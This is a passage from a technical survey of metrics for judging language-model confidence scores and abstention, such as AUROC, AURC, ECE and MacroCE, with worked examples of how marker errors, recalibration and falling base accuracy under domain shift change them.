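Such conflicts may be uncommon in large comparisons. Amit and colleagues pooled parts from many responses and found an almost perfect rank correlation between AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio, even though the prediction-rejection ratio gives extra weight to confident errors. Despite a high correlation over many results, the two metrics can still rank two close competitors in opposite orders.

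### Marking errors that don't depend on confidence

Marking mistakes affect AUROC as well as the area measures. The simplest case is a marker whose mistakes are unrelated to confidence. Let u be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and v the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. A derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to:

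measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + v − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

Marking errors of this kind pull AUROC toward 0.5. They shrink the differences in AUROC between confidence scores, but with enough data they don't change the order, provided u + v is greater than 1. Amit and colleagues reach the same result in a different way. Better confidence scores lose more AUROC. If half the answers are right and the marker randomly reverses 10% of the marks, the measured AUROC of a perfect confidence score falls from 1 to 0.90, while that of a score at 0.5 doesn't change.

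Under domain shift, the formula implies that marking errors can make a confidence score appear to rank answers better in the new domain when its true AUROC has not changed. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in both domains, and the marker rejects 20% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one. If true accuracy is 80% in the original domain, almost half of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC is 0.67. If true accuracy falls to 40% in the new domain, only 12% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.76. The increase occurs only because genuine errors outnumber the marker's mistakes by more in the new domain.

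### Markers and confidence scores that share a bias

Marking errors are more damaging when they depend on something that also affects confidence. Santilli and colleagues identify answer length as one such factor. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and two models reply "Paris" and "The capital of France is the city of Paris". ROUGE-L, a common automatic marker, scores word overlap with the reference and, in its usual form, penalizes extra words, so the long reply scores 0.2 out of 1 and fails a cutoff of 0.3 or 0.5.

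Many confidence scores penalize length too. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts. If a one-word answer and a nine-word answer are both right, and each word has a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the long one 0.39. When the marker accepts the short answer but wrongly rejects the long one, AUROC counts the pair as correctly ranked, although it shouldn't count the pair at all.

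Santilli and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the marker. They evaluated eight confidence methods on four question answering datasets, using four language models of about 7 billion parameters and seven kinds of marker. The models had to answer in one brief but complete sentence. The ranking of the methods by average AUROC changed with the marker. Answer length alone, used as a confidence score, was competitive under markers based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when language models did the marking.

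To find out which markers to trust, they collected four human judgments on each of 450 answers from one of the models. Language-model judges agreed most with the human judgments, and the markers with the highest agreement also gave more stable rankings of the confidence methods. Markers based on word overlap were very sensitive to the cutoff for counting an answer as right, and the best cutoff differed between datasets. A cutoff that suits the familiar domain may therefore distort AUROC in the new one. *Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty methods for language models, also found that the ranking of these methods became unstable as the cutoff varied.

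Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges, but warn that the judges could also share biases with confidence scores, especially if the same model produces the judgments and the scores. Their human labels come from short factual questions answered by a single model, so they don't show that a judge will work equally well for other kinds of questions or other models.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared AUROC under human and automatic marking directly. They used four language models, seven confidence methods and questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA, a dataset that includes ambiguous questions. They grouped the automatic markers by how well they agreed with human marks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, with the average rank out of seven that each group of markers gave to two of the methods:

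| Confidence method | AUROC, human marks | Rank, human marks | Rank, good markers | Rank, poor markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other sampled answers | 0.82 | 1 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.67 | 7 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

Poor markers almost reversed the methods' ranking by AUROC. They raised the entropy method's AUROC by an average of 0.29. Random marking errors can't explain this rise, because they would have pulled the AUROC toward 0.5. Good markers preserved the ranking but lowered the best method's AUROC by 0.08. Across the experiments, the best method usually lost the most, but not always. With Llama-3.2-3B on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, for example, it stayed near the top even with poor markers.

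Each comparison used only about 100 human-marked answers, so small differences in AUROC could be due to chance. Choosing the best method by its human-marked AUROC also favors methods that scored well by chance in that sample, so some later decline is likely. A near-complete reversal is harder to explain by either problem.

Automatic markers with similar overall agreement with people still differed in how well they reproduced the human ranking of the confidence methods. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking both whether a marker agrees with people on individual answers and whether human and automatic marks rank the methods alike. They reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. About 60% reported AUROC and 61 relied on automatic marking, but only 14 of those 61 checked their marker against human judgments.

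## Expected calibration error

AURC, coverage at a target accuracy and AUROC depend only on how the confidence scores rank the answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) treats the scores as probabilities and measures how far they are from the actual accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

### Computing the error from bins

Answers rarely share exactly the same score, so evaluators sort them into bins of similar scores, usually ten bins of equal width. They find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

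ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin / n) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Suppose the answers in the ten-answer example have the following scores:

| Bin | Scores and marks | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.97 R, 0.95 R, 0.93 W | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.88 R, 0.85 R, 0.82 R | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.76 W, 0.74 R | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
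| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.65 W | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.55 W | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

The weighted average of the gaps is 0.30. The model is underconfident between 0.8 and 0.9, where all three answers are right, and overconfident everywhere else.

ECE depends on how the answers are binned. With a single bin, it would be 0.21, the difference between the average confidence of 0.81 and the base accuracy of 0.60, because the underconfident answers would offset some of the overconfident ones. With a separate bin for each answer, it would be 0.37. Merging bins never raises ECE, so wide bins can hide calibration errors. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) warns that binned ECE can severely underestimate the true calibration error.

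Random variation has the opposite effect and raises the measured error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual calculation overestimates the binned error, possibly by different amounts for different models. If a bin holds 50 answers with a stated confidence of 60%, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the bin's accuracy and confidence will still differ by 5.5 percentage points on average. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is 1.2 points. A small test set from a new domain can therefore show a higher ECE than a large familiar one even if the model is equally well calibrated on both.

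Papers also handle the bins differently. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) compares accuracy with the midpoint of the bin instead of the average confidence. By that rule, a model that gives every answer 62% confidence and gets 62% right has an ECE of 3 points instead of zero.

### Low calibration error with a useless ranking

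The table scores the same ten answers with four sets of confidence scores.

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | AURC | Cov@80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.222 | 60% |
| Original scores, each lowered by 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.222 | 60% |
| 0.60 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.400 | 0% |
| 0.10 down to 0.01, with every right answer first | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.113 | 70% |

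Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to base accuracy, produces a perfect ECE, but nobody could use that score to decide which questions to answer. The perfect ranking has the worst ECE because all its scores are far too low. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which trains language models to state their confidence, reports AUROC as well as ECE because of the constant-score problem.

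Lowering every score by 0.21 improves ECE and leaves the other measures unchanged. Any strictly increasing change to the scores also leaves those measures unchanged, because it preserves the order of the scores. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about recalibration in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same fact to argue that AUROC is less useful for deployment, since it can stay the same when all of a model's confidences are inflated.

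Some recalibration methods aren't strictly increasing, so they can create ties between confidence scores. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a curve that never falls but may have flat stretches. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) used it to cut ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, while AURC fell only from 0.079 to 0.076. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers, so new ties are a likelier cause of the lower AURC than better error discrimination, which is the paper's explanation.

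Ties can also make the ranking worse. This happened when Amit and colleagues replaced scores with values calibrated bin by bin, even though this gave the lowest ECE of the methods they compared.

### Temperature scaling can reorder answers

Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, divides a model's raw outputs by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, which lowers the highest one. The model's best answer to each question stays the same, but when there are more than two options, the ranking of questions by their top probability can change.

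Suppose a model gives its top answer to question A a probability of 0.60, with one rival at 0.40. On question B, the top answer has 0.65 and seven rivals have 0.05 each. Setting the temperature T to 2 is the same as taking the square root of every probability and rescaling so that they sum to one. The top answer then has 0.55 on question A and 0.34 on question B. This reverses which answer has the higher confidence, because the seven weak rivals on B together gain more probability than the single strong rival on A. The reversal can't happen if every question has only two options.

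The effect of temperature scaling on abstention varies. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found that it usually improved both AUROC and ECE across 523 image classifiers. Rabanser and Papernot found that it consistently improved ECE but left excess AURC largely unchanged. Cattelan and Silva choose the temperature that minimizes AURC rather than the usual calibration objective, because the best temperature for one may not be the best for the other.

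### A constant score on HotpotQA

In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) showed that the constant-score problem affects real comparisons of question answering systems. Their system retrieves ten Wikipedia passages, and a reader model proposes ten answer spans from each. For each span, the system adds the scores for the passage and for the span's start and end, then converts the 100 totals into probabilities. They trained the system on Natural Questions and tested it on that dataset and three others. They chose the temperature to minimize ECE on held-out Natural Questions development questions.

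| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9% | 27.1 | 4.0 |
| HotpotQA | 24.9% | 41.0 | 12.5 |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 25.4 | 6.4 |
| SQuAD | 12.4% | 41.7 | 12.4 |

ECE is in percentage points here. Temperature scaling reduced it greatly on every dataset. But on HotpotQA, almost all confidence scores after scaling were between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. In the run used to compare methods, average confidence was 0.45 for right answers and 0.36 for wrong ones.

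In that comparison, Si and colleagues included a baseline that gives every answer the system's accuracy on the development questions. They also proposed a consistency method, which saves five versions of the model during training and checks how many of them give the same answer as the final one. If enough do, the answer gets a confidence of 1, and otherwise 0. These are the results on HotpotQA, with MacroCE, their alternative to ECE, in the last column:

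| Method | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 44.4 | 46.2 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 11.3 | 50.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 13.7 | 45.6 |
| Classifier trained on features of the question and answer | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Separate model that rescores the answers | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Original ranking, with scores changed to 0 or 1 | 38.6 | 44.4 |
| Consistency method | 41.3 | 39.0 |

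The constant score has the lowest ECE, although it came from another domain. It was 35.75%, the accuracy on that domain, and accuracy on HotpotQA was 24.50%, so its ECE is the difference, 11.25 points. Temperature scaling has a higher ECE, even though its scores contain some information about which answers are right.

We can also use the published error rates to evaluate the consistency method as an abstention rule. The method gave 66% of right answers and 44% of wrong ones a confidence of 1. A system that gave only those answers would cover 49% of questions with 33% accuracy, up from 24.5% at full coverage. The 36% of answers with the highest original scores were only 30% accurate. The consistency method therefore achieved higher accuracy at higher coverage than the original scores, although its ECE is far worse than the constant score's.

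The method's high ECE is still warranted, because the method assigns 100% confidence to answers that are wrong two times in three. Anyone who read that confidence as the probability of a correct answer would be badly misled.

### What MacroCE measures

Si and colleagues object that ECE lets overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out within a bin. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) later used MacroCE alongside ECE for the same reason. But some of this cancelling follows from what a probability means. If a model gives ten answers 70% confidence and seven are right, its confidence was accurate, even though it was too low for each right answer and too high for each wrong one.

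MacroCE, short for macro-average calibration error, removes the bins and gives right and wrong answers equal weight:

MacroCE = ½ × [average of (1 − confidence) over right answers + average confidence over wrong answers].

MacroCE simplifies to ½ × [1 − (average confidence of right answers − average confidence of wrong answers)]. It depends only on the difference between the two averages, so giving every answer the same confidence yields 50 on the percentage scale. If every confidence is 0 or 1, MacroCE equals one minus AUROC. The consistency method's 39.0 on HotpotQA therefore corresponds to an AUROC of 0.61, only moderately better than chance.

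When scores can take other values, MacroCE favors extreme confidence over accurate confidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easy half of its questions right and 30% of the other half. If it states 90% and 30% as its confidence, its ECE is zero and its MacroCE is 31 points. If it states 100% and 0% instead, which leaves the ranking unchanged, its ECE rises to 20 points but its MacroCE improves to 19.

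More generally, a model minimizes its expected MacroCE by assigning 100% confidence to every answer whose chance of being right is above base accuracy and 0% to every answer below it. MacroCE therefore penalizes accurate confidence estimates. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, expected MacroCE would be lower with a confidence of 100% in a domain with 50% base accuracy, and with a confidence of 0% in a domain with 70% base accuracy.

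The same effect appears in the published results. Changing the original scores to 0 or 1 without changing the ranking lowered MacroCE from 46.2 to 44.4 on HotpotQA. The effect explains only part of the consistency method's advantage. When Si and colleagues used the share of agreeing model versions as the confidence, without rounding it to 0 or 1, MacroCE was 40.7, well below the other methods.

Si and colleagues prefer absolute errors to squared ones because squared errors favor confidence in the middle of the range, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They acknowledge in their limitations section that MacroCE doesn't suit every use, because it encourages confidence near 0 or 1 and some applications may need a middling confidence to convey real uncertainty.

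### Changing the accuracy by resampling

Si and colleagues tested how the measures respond to accuracy by resampling the system's predictions so that 10%, 50% or 90% were correct, with the same accuracy in the development and test sets.

| Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | MacroCE before scaling | MacroCE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.0 | 11.5 | 44.3 | 46.9 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 5.6 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
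| 90% | 8.0 | 9.1 | 45.3 | 47.8 |

Before scaling, ECE falls as accuracy rises because the model's high confidence becomes more appropriate. MacroCE hardly changes.

They then gave the development and test sets different accuracies. A temperature chosen on development questions with 90% accuracy made the model more confident, and ECE rose from 7.2 on those questions to 80.5 on test questions with 10% accuracy. With the accuracies swapped, ECE rose from 12.2 to 63.9. MacroCE stayed between 46.6 and 47.5 throughout.

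Si and colleagues conclude that MacroCE is the more reliable measure. But resampling changes only how many answers are right and how many are wrong, so MacroCE, like AUROC, stays nearly constant for a given set of scores. It can still change in a real new domain. MacroCE worsened from 31.7 on Natural Questions to 39.0 on HotpotQA for the consistency method, but improved from 43.6 on Natural Questions to 39.5 on SQuAD for the unscaled scores, although accuracy was much lower on SQuAD.

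### The human study

Si and colleagues also asked 20 people to judge whether the system's answers to 100 questions from Natural Questions were right. Five saw no confidence scores, and the other three groups of five each saw scores from a different method. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, with recall, the share of right answers that people accepted.

| Confidence shown | ECE | MacroCE | Precision | Recall | F1 |
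|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Original scores | 30.4 | 44.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.7 | 42.5 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Consistency method | 33.1 | 31.7 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

MacroCE ranks the three methods in the same order as F1, but ECE does not. People would have reached an F1 of 0.64 by always following the consistency scores, but they sometimes overruled the scores and did worse.

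However, the study is weak evidence for MacroCE as a measure. About 35% of the sampled answers were right, so accepting all of them would have given an F1 of 0.52, better than two of the four groups. People can also accept answers scored 1 and reject those scored 0, while someone who sees 40% has to choose a cutoff. The study would have needed a group that saw the original ranking reduced to 0 and 1 to separate this advantage from the effect of better information. It also tested only familiar questions.

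In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) later used MacroCE under domain shift. They trained a model on SQuAD, tested calibrators on six other datasets and also reported an AUC.

### Disagreement in newer language models

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared asking a language model for its confidence as a percentage with using the probability of the words in its answer as its confidence. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and read the word probabilities after different prompts. The table averages results over five models and four question answering datasets.

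| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage the model states | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Word probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Word probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

After the bare question, word probability has a better ECE than the stated percentage but a worse AUROC and AURC. Changing the prompt greatly improves its ranking but barely changes its average ECE, even though the errors are in opposite directions. The average word probability was usually too low after the bare question (0.149) and always too high after the original prompt (0.732).

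Which prompt gives the better ECE therefore depends on accuracy. The higher scores were better calibrated in 8 of the 10 cases where a model got more than half the questions right, and in none where it got less than half right. Stricter marking had a similar effect. Exact match lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average and changed the ECE gap between stated percentages and bare-question word probabilities by 0.181, always in favor of the word probabilities, which were low. The AUROC gap changed by only 0.033. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE.

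Amit and colleagues report that models trained to reason had lower ECE than ordinary models of the same design and size. In their statistical analysis, higher accuracy explained the difference, and reasoning had no significant further effect. An overconfident model becomes better calibrated if it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence becomes less reliable at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

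Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested abstention on PopQA, a question set with many obscure facts. Their method asks a model for its confidence, states the rewards for answering and abstaining, and adds principles such as truthfulness. They compared it with a threshold on stated confidence, and also tested word probabilities where these were available.

| Model and method | Coverage | Error rate among answers given | ECE on all questions |
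|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.172 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.104 |
| Llama-3-8B, stated confidence | 44.7% | 57.1% | 0.533 |
| Llama-3-8B, word probability | 44.7% | 60.5% | 0.443 |

In both comparisons, the method with the lower ECE made more errors at the same coverage. Base accuracy was similar within each pair, so it explains little of the difference. For Llama-3-8B, I-CALM had both a lower error rate and a lower ECE than stated confidence, so the two measures don't always conflict.

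### When calibration matters for abstention

Calibration matters when someone reads the threshold as a probability. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the best threshold as λ/(1 + λ), so with a penalty of 4 points the system should answer only when its answer is at least 80% likely to be right. If answers with a stated confidence of 85% are right only half the time, the system loses an average of 1.5 points on each one.

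Without labelled questions to reset the threshold, the rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which is a strong assumption in a new domain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trained language models to state calibrated confidence and improved their calibration on new domains, but calibration error there often remained high.

*BAS* (2026) proposes a measure for this use. It sets the penalty so that the best threshold is t, then averages the score over all values of t from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence s scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). Unlike MacroCE, this measure rewards accurate confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.23 on average if its stated confidence is 60%, but −0.85 if its stated confidence is 99%. The penalty has no upper limit, so one wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate the result, as *Confidence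 Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns.

Calibration can also affect the ranking itself when a test combines scores from two domains. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of familiar and new questions, and the model is more confident on the new ones, as follows:

| Domain | Base accuracy | Confidence of right answers | Confidence of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| New | 40% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

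The ranking is perfect within each domain, with an AUROC of 1. On the combined set, AUROC is 0.50, because every wrong answer to a new question outranks every right answer to a familiar one. Lowering all the new scores by 0.2 brings the combined AUROC back to 1. This correction is strictly increasing within the new domain but not across the combined set, so it can change the combined ranking but not the ranking within either domain.

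*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates ECE and AUROC separately for each dataset and then averages them. In this example, the average AUROC would be 1 with or without the correction. But a user who applies one threshold to both kinds of question would get the combined ranking. This matters in practice because MaxProb is overconfident on new domains.

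## How the measures move when base accuracy falls

Published results rarely show how much of a measure's change in a new domain comes from lower accuracy and how much from a worse ranking of answers by confidence. An invented example can separate the two. Base accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and then to 40%, while the distributions of confidence scores for right answers and for wrong answers stay the same.

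### A confidence score with two levels

Score A is either high or low. In every domain, it is high for 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Ties are broken at random, as in *ShiftGuard*.

If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one has high confidence and the wrong one has low confidence 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). They tie 32% of the time, and a tie counts as half, so AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 regardless of base accuracy.

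Statisticians call this change prior probability shift, or label shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common but still presents in the same way. Here, wrong answers become more common, but the distribution of their confidence scores stays the same.

### The calculation at 60% accuracy

With 1,000 questions and a base accuracy of 60%, the answers divide as follows:

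| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Wrong | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 27.3% | 60% |

Each measure follows from these counts:

- AURC: selective risk stays at 80/560, or 14.3%, until the system has given all 560 high answers. This stretch adds 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.080 to the area. At any higher coverage c, the risk is [0.08 + 0.727 × (c − 0.56)]/c, which adds 0.130 between c = 0.56 and c = 1. The total is 0.210.
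- Excess AURC: a perfect ranking has an area of 0.4 + 0.6 × ln(0.6) = 0.094, which leaves an excess of 0.117 before rounding.
- Normalized AURC: a random ranking has an excess of 0.306, and 0.117/0.306 = 0.38.
- AUGRC: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4²/2 = 0.128.
- Cov@80: the 560 high answers are more than 80% accurate, so the system can add some low ones. After 61 of them it has given 621 answers, about 497 of them right, which is exactly 80%. Coverage is 62%.
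- ECE: suppose the scores still carry the probabilities that were correct at 80% base accuracy, 94.1% for high and 50% for low. The error is then 0.56 × (0.941 − 0.857) + 0.44 × (0.500 − 0.273) = 0.15.

The same steps give the other two columns:

| Base accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AURC | 0.084 | 0.210 | 0.389 |
| Excess AURC | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.155 |
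| Normalized AURC | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| AUGRC | 0.052 | 0.128 | 0.228 |
| Cov@80 | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| ECE with the old probabilities | 0 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Coverage if the system gives only high answers | 68% | 56% | 44% |
| Selective accuracy of those answers | 94% | 86% | 73% |

### Why each number moves

AURC rises by 0.305 between the first column and the last. It would rise by 0.212 even with a perfect ranking, so more than two-thirds of the increase comes from the fall in base accuracy rather than from the confidence score.

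Excess AURC removes that part and still more than doubles, because a good ranking can gain more when the model is less accurate. Rabanser and Papernot found that the curve of accuracy against coverage dropped further below that of a perfect ranking as the shift grew, and they concluded that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. They may be right, but the same gap widens here from 0.063 to 0.155 with no change in AUROC.

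Normalized AURC rises much less, from 0.35 to 0.42. In score A's high group, 6% of answers are wrong in the first column and 27% in the last, and AURC gives those errors the most weight. Part of the worsening in normalized AURC that Cattelan and Silva saw on less accurate classifiers could therefore occur even if the confidence distributions of right and wrong answers did not change.

As accuracy falls, AUGRC rises almost entirely because the model is wrong more often. Of its two terms, the one that depends on ranking is 0.032 at 80% accuracy and 0.048 at both 60% and 40%, while the one that depends on accuracy alone rises from 0.020 to 0.080 to 0.180.

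Cov@80 can drop abruptly as base accuracy falls. At 50% base accuracy, score A's high group is exactly 80% accurate and covers half the questions. At 49%, the group falls just short of 80%, so the system can't meet the target at any coverage and Cov@80 drops to zero. A slightly stricter marker could cause that one-point difference in base accuracy.

ECE rises because the stated probabilities hardly change in the new domain. Average confidence falls from 80% to 75% to 69%, while accuracy falls by 20 points each time. After each drop, the scores are too high, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy.

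### A threshold that stays where it was

If the operator gives only high-confidence answers in every domain, selective accuracy falls from 94% in the first domain to 86% in the second and 73% in the third. The system answers 4 of every 100 questions wrongly in the first domain and 12 of every 100 in the third.

When the new domain is easier, the opposite error occurs, and a rule that suited 40% accuracy would be needlessly strict at 80%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports both errors for language models. A threshold set on TriviaQA let them answer too often on PopQA, and one set on PopQA made them abstain too often on TriviaQA.

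An operator who knows the new base accuracy can correct the probabilities without building a new score. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) gives the rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds that an answer is right change by the same factor for every answer:

factor = [new a/(1 − new a)] / [old a/(1 − old a)].

When accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the factor is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The odds for a high answer fall from 16 to 6, a probability of 85.7%, and the odds for a low answer fall from 1 to 0.375, a probability of 27.3%. These probabilities match the counts above, so ECE returns to zero. Rescaling the odds doesn't change the order of the answers, so every other measure keeps the value it had at 60% accuracy.

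### A smaller group of surer answers

Score B gives high confidence to fewer answers than A does, only 40% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.69, well below A's 0.80.

| | A at 80% | B at 80% | A at 60% | B at 60% | A at 40% | B at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| AURC | 0.084 | 0.099 | 0.210 | 0.231 | 0.389 | 0.406 |
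| AUGRC | 0.052 | 0.070 | 0.128 | 0.154 | 0.228 | 0.254 |
| Cov@80 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 38% | 0% | 22% |

Score A has better AUROC, AURC and AUGRC than the other score at every base accuracy. The two have the same Cov@80 at 80% base accuracy, because the system can answer every question with either score. A's Cov@80 is much higher at 60% base accuracy but lower at 40%.

With 1,000 questions and 40% accuracy, A's high group has 440 answers, of which 320 are right. B's has 172, of which 160 are right. A's group has twice as many right answers but is only 73% accurate, so it contributes nothing to Cov@80. B's group is 93% accurate, and B can add 44 answers from its low group before accuracy drops to the 80% target.

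Among answers with high scores, the odds of being right equal the base odds, a/(1 − a), where a is the base accuracy, multiplied by the ratio of the rate of high scores among right answers to the rate among wrong answers. This ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for score A and 0.4/0.02 = 20 for score B. A target accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so A can reach it only if the base odds are at least 1, or a base accuracy of 50%. B needs base odds of only 0.2, or a base accuracy of about 17%.

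The reversal depends on how strict the target is relative to base accuracy, so a stricter target produces it even without domain shift. On the familiar questions, where base accuracy is 80%, Cov@95 is 0% for A and 37% for B. An evaluator who reported Cov@95 alongside Cov@80 would have seen B's advantage before testing any new questions.

At 40% base accuracy, the two risk-coverage curves cross at 25% coverage. B is more accurate below that point and A above it. A has the better AURC because it leads over the wider range of coverage.

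### If the ranking changes as well

These results all depend on the distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong answers each staying the same as accuracy falls. Suppose instead that, at 60% accuracy, score A gives high values to 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| | 80% accuracy | 60%, same ranking quality | 60%, weaker ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
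| AURC | 0.084 | 0.210 | 0.298 |
| Excess AURC | 0.063 | 0.117 | 0.205 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| AUGRC | 0.052 | 0.128 | 0.164 |
| Cov@80 | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| ECE with the old probabilities | 0 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Selective accuracy of high answers | 94% | 86% | 75% |

Normalized AURC, which barely changed with accuracy, now rises from 0.38 to 0.67. Lower accuracy raises AURC by 0.126 and weaker ranking raises it by another 0.088, but an evaluator who had only the first and last values couldn't separate the two effects. ECE improves because the weaker score gives fewer high values, which lowers average confidence and brings it closer to accuracy.

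B's advantage at 40% accuracy is also fragile. If 7% of its wrong answers had high confidence instead of 2%, its AUROC would fall only from 0.69 to 0.665. But its Cov@80 would fall from 22% to zero, because its high-confidence group would be 79% accurate.

Harder tasks alone can weaken the ranking of answers by confidence, because even an ideal judge can't tell which guesses will turn out right, as Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance*. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) examined 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their correctness and found that many depend strongly on task performance. Both worked mainly with two-choice tasks, where half of all guesses are right.

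In open-ended question answering, a blind guess is almost always wrong, so AUROC can rise when base accuracy falls. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% because half the familiar questions are replaced by ones the model cannot answer, and it gets all of these wrong with low confidence. Score A's AUROC rises to 0.88, and Cov@80 is 41% instead of zero. Base accuracy falls as much as before, but the extra errors are easy to filter out.

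Experiments on language models show a similar range. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random. Accuracy fell, but in three of four models confidence still removed nearly the same share of the uncertainty about correctness. Score A would also produce nearly flat values (0.25, 0.28 and 0.28), so fixed distributions are a plausible approximation for that experiment. The approximation fails badly for the medical questions in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026). Three confidence signals had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on two question sets but 0.45 to 0.47 on a harder one, MedXpertQA, and five correction methods couldn't repair them.

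The overall distributions can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if they stay fixed within every task. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) compared pairs of uncertainty methods on one language model's answers to four tasks. In 239 pairs, one method had the better AUROC within every task, but in 66 of these pairs the other method had the better overall AUROC for some mix of the tasks.

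### A real score close to score A

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier to judge a language model's answers from the model's internal state. Nearly all the training questions came from SQuAD. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted 76% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones, close to score A's rates. They then applied the classifier unchanged to six other question answering datasets, where the language model was less accurate.

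They note that their data don't separate the effects of lower accuracy and changed confidence, but the published figures are enough to estimate the two effects separately at the fixed threshold. The middle column of the table below applies the acceptance rates from the familiar domain to the new base accuracy.

| | Familiar questions | New questions, if the rates had stayed the same | New questions, actual |
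|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | 81% | 65% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 76% | 76% | 63% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18% | 18% | about 16% |
| Coverage | 65% | 56% | about 47% |
| Selective accuracy | 95% | 89% | 88% |

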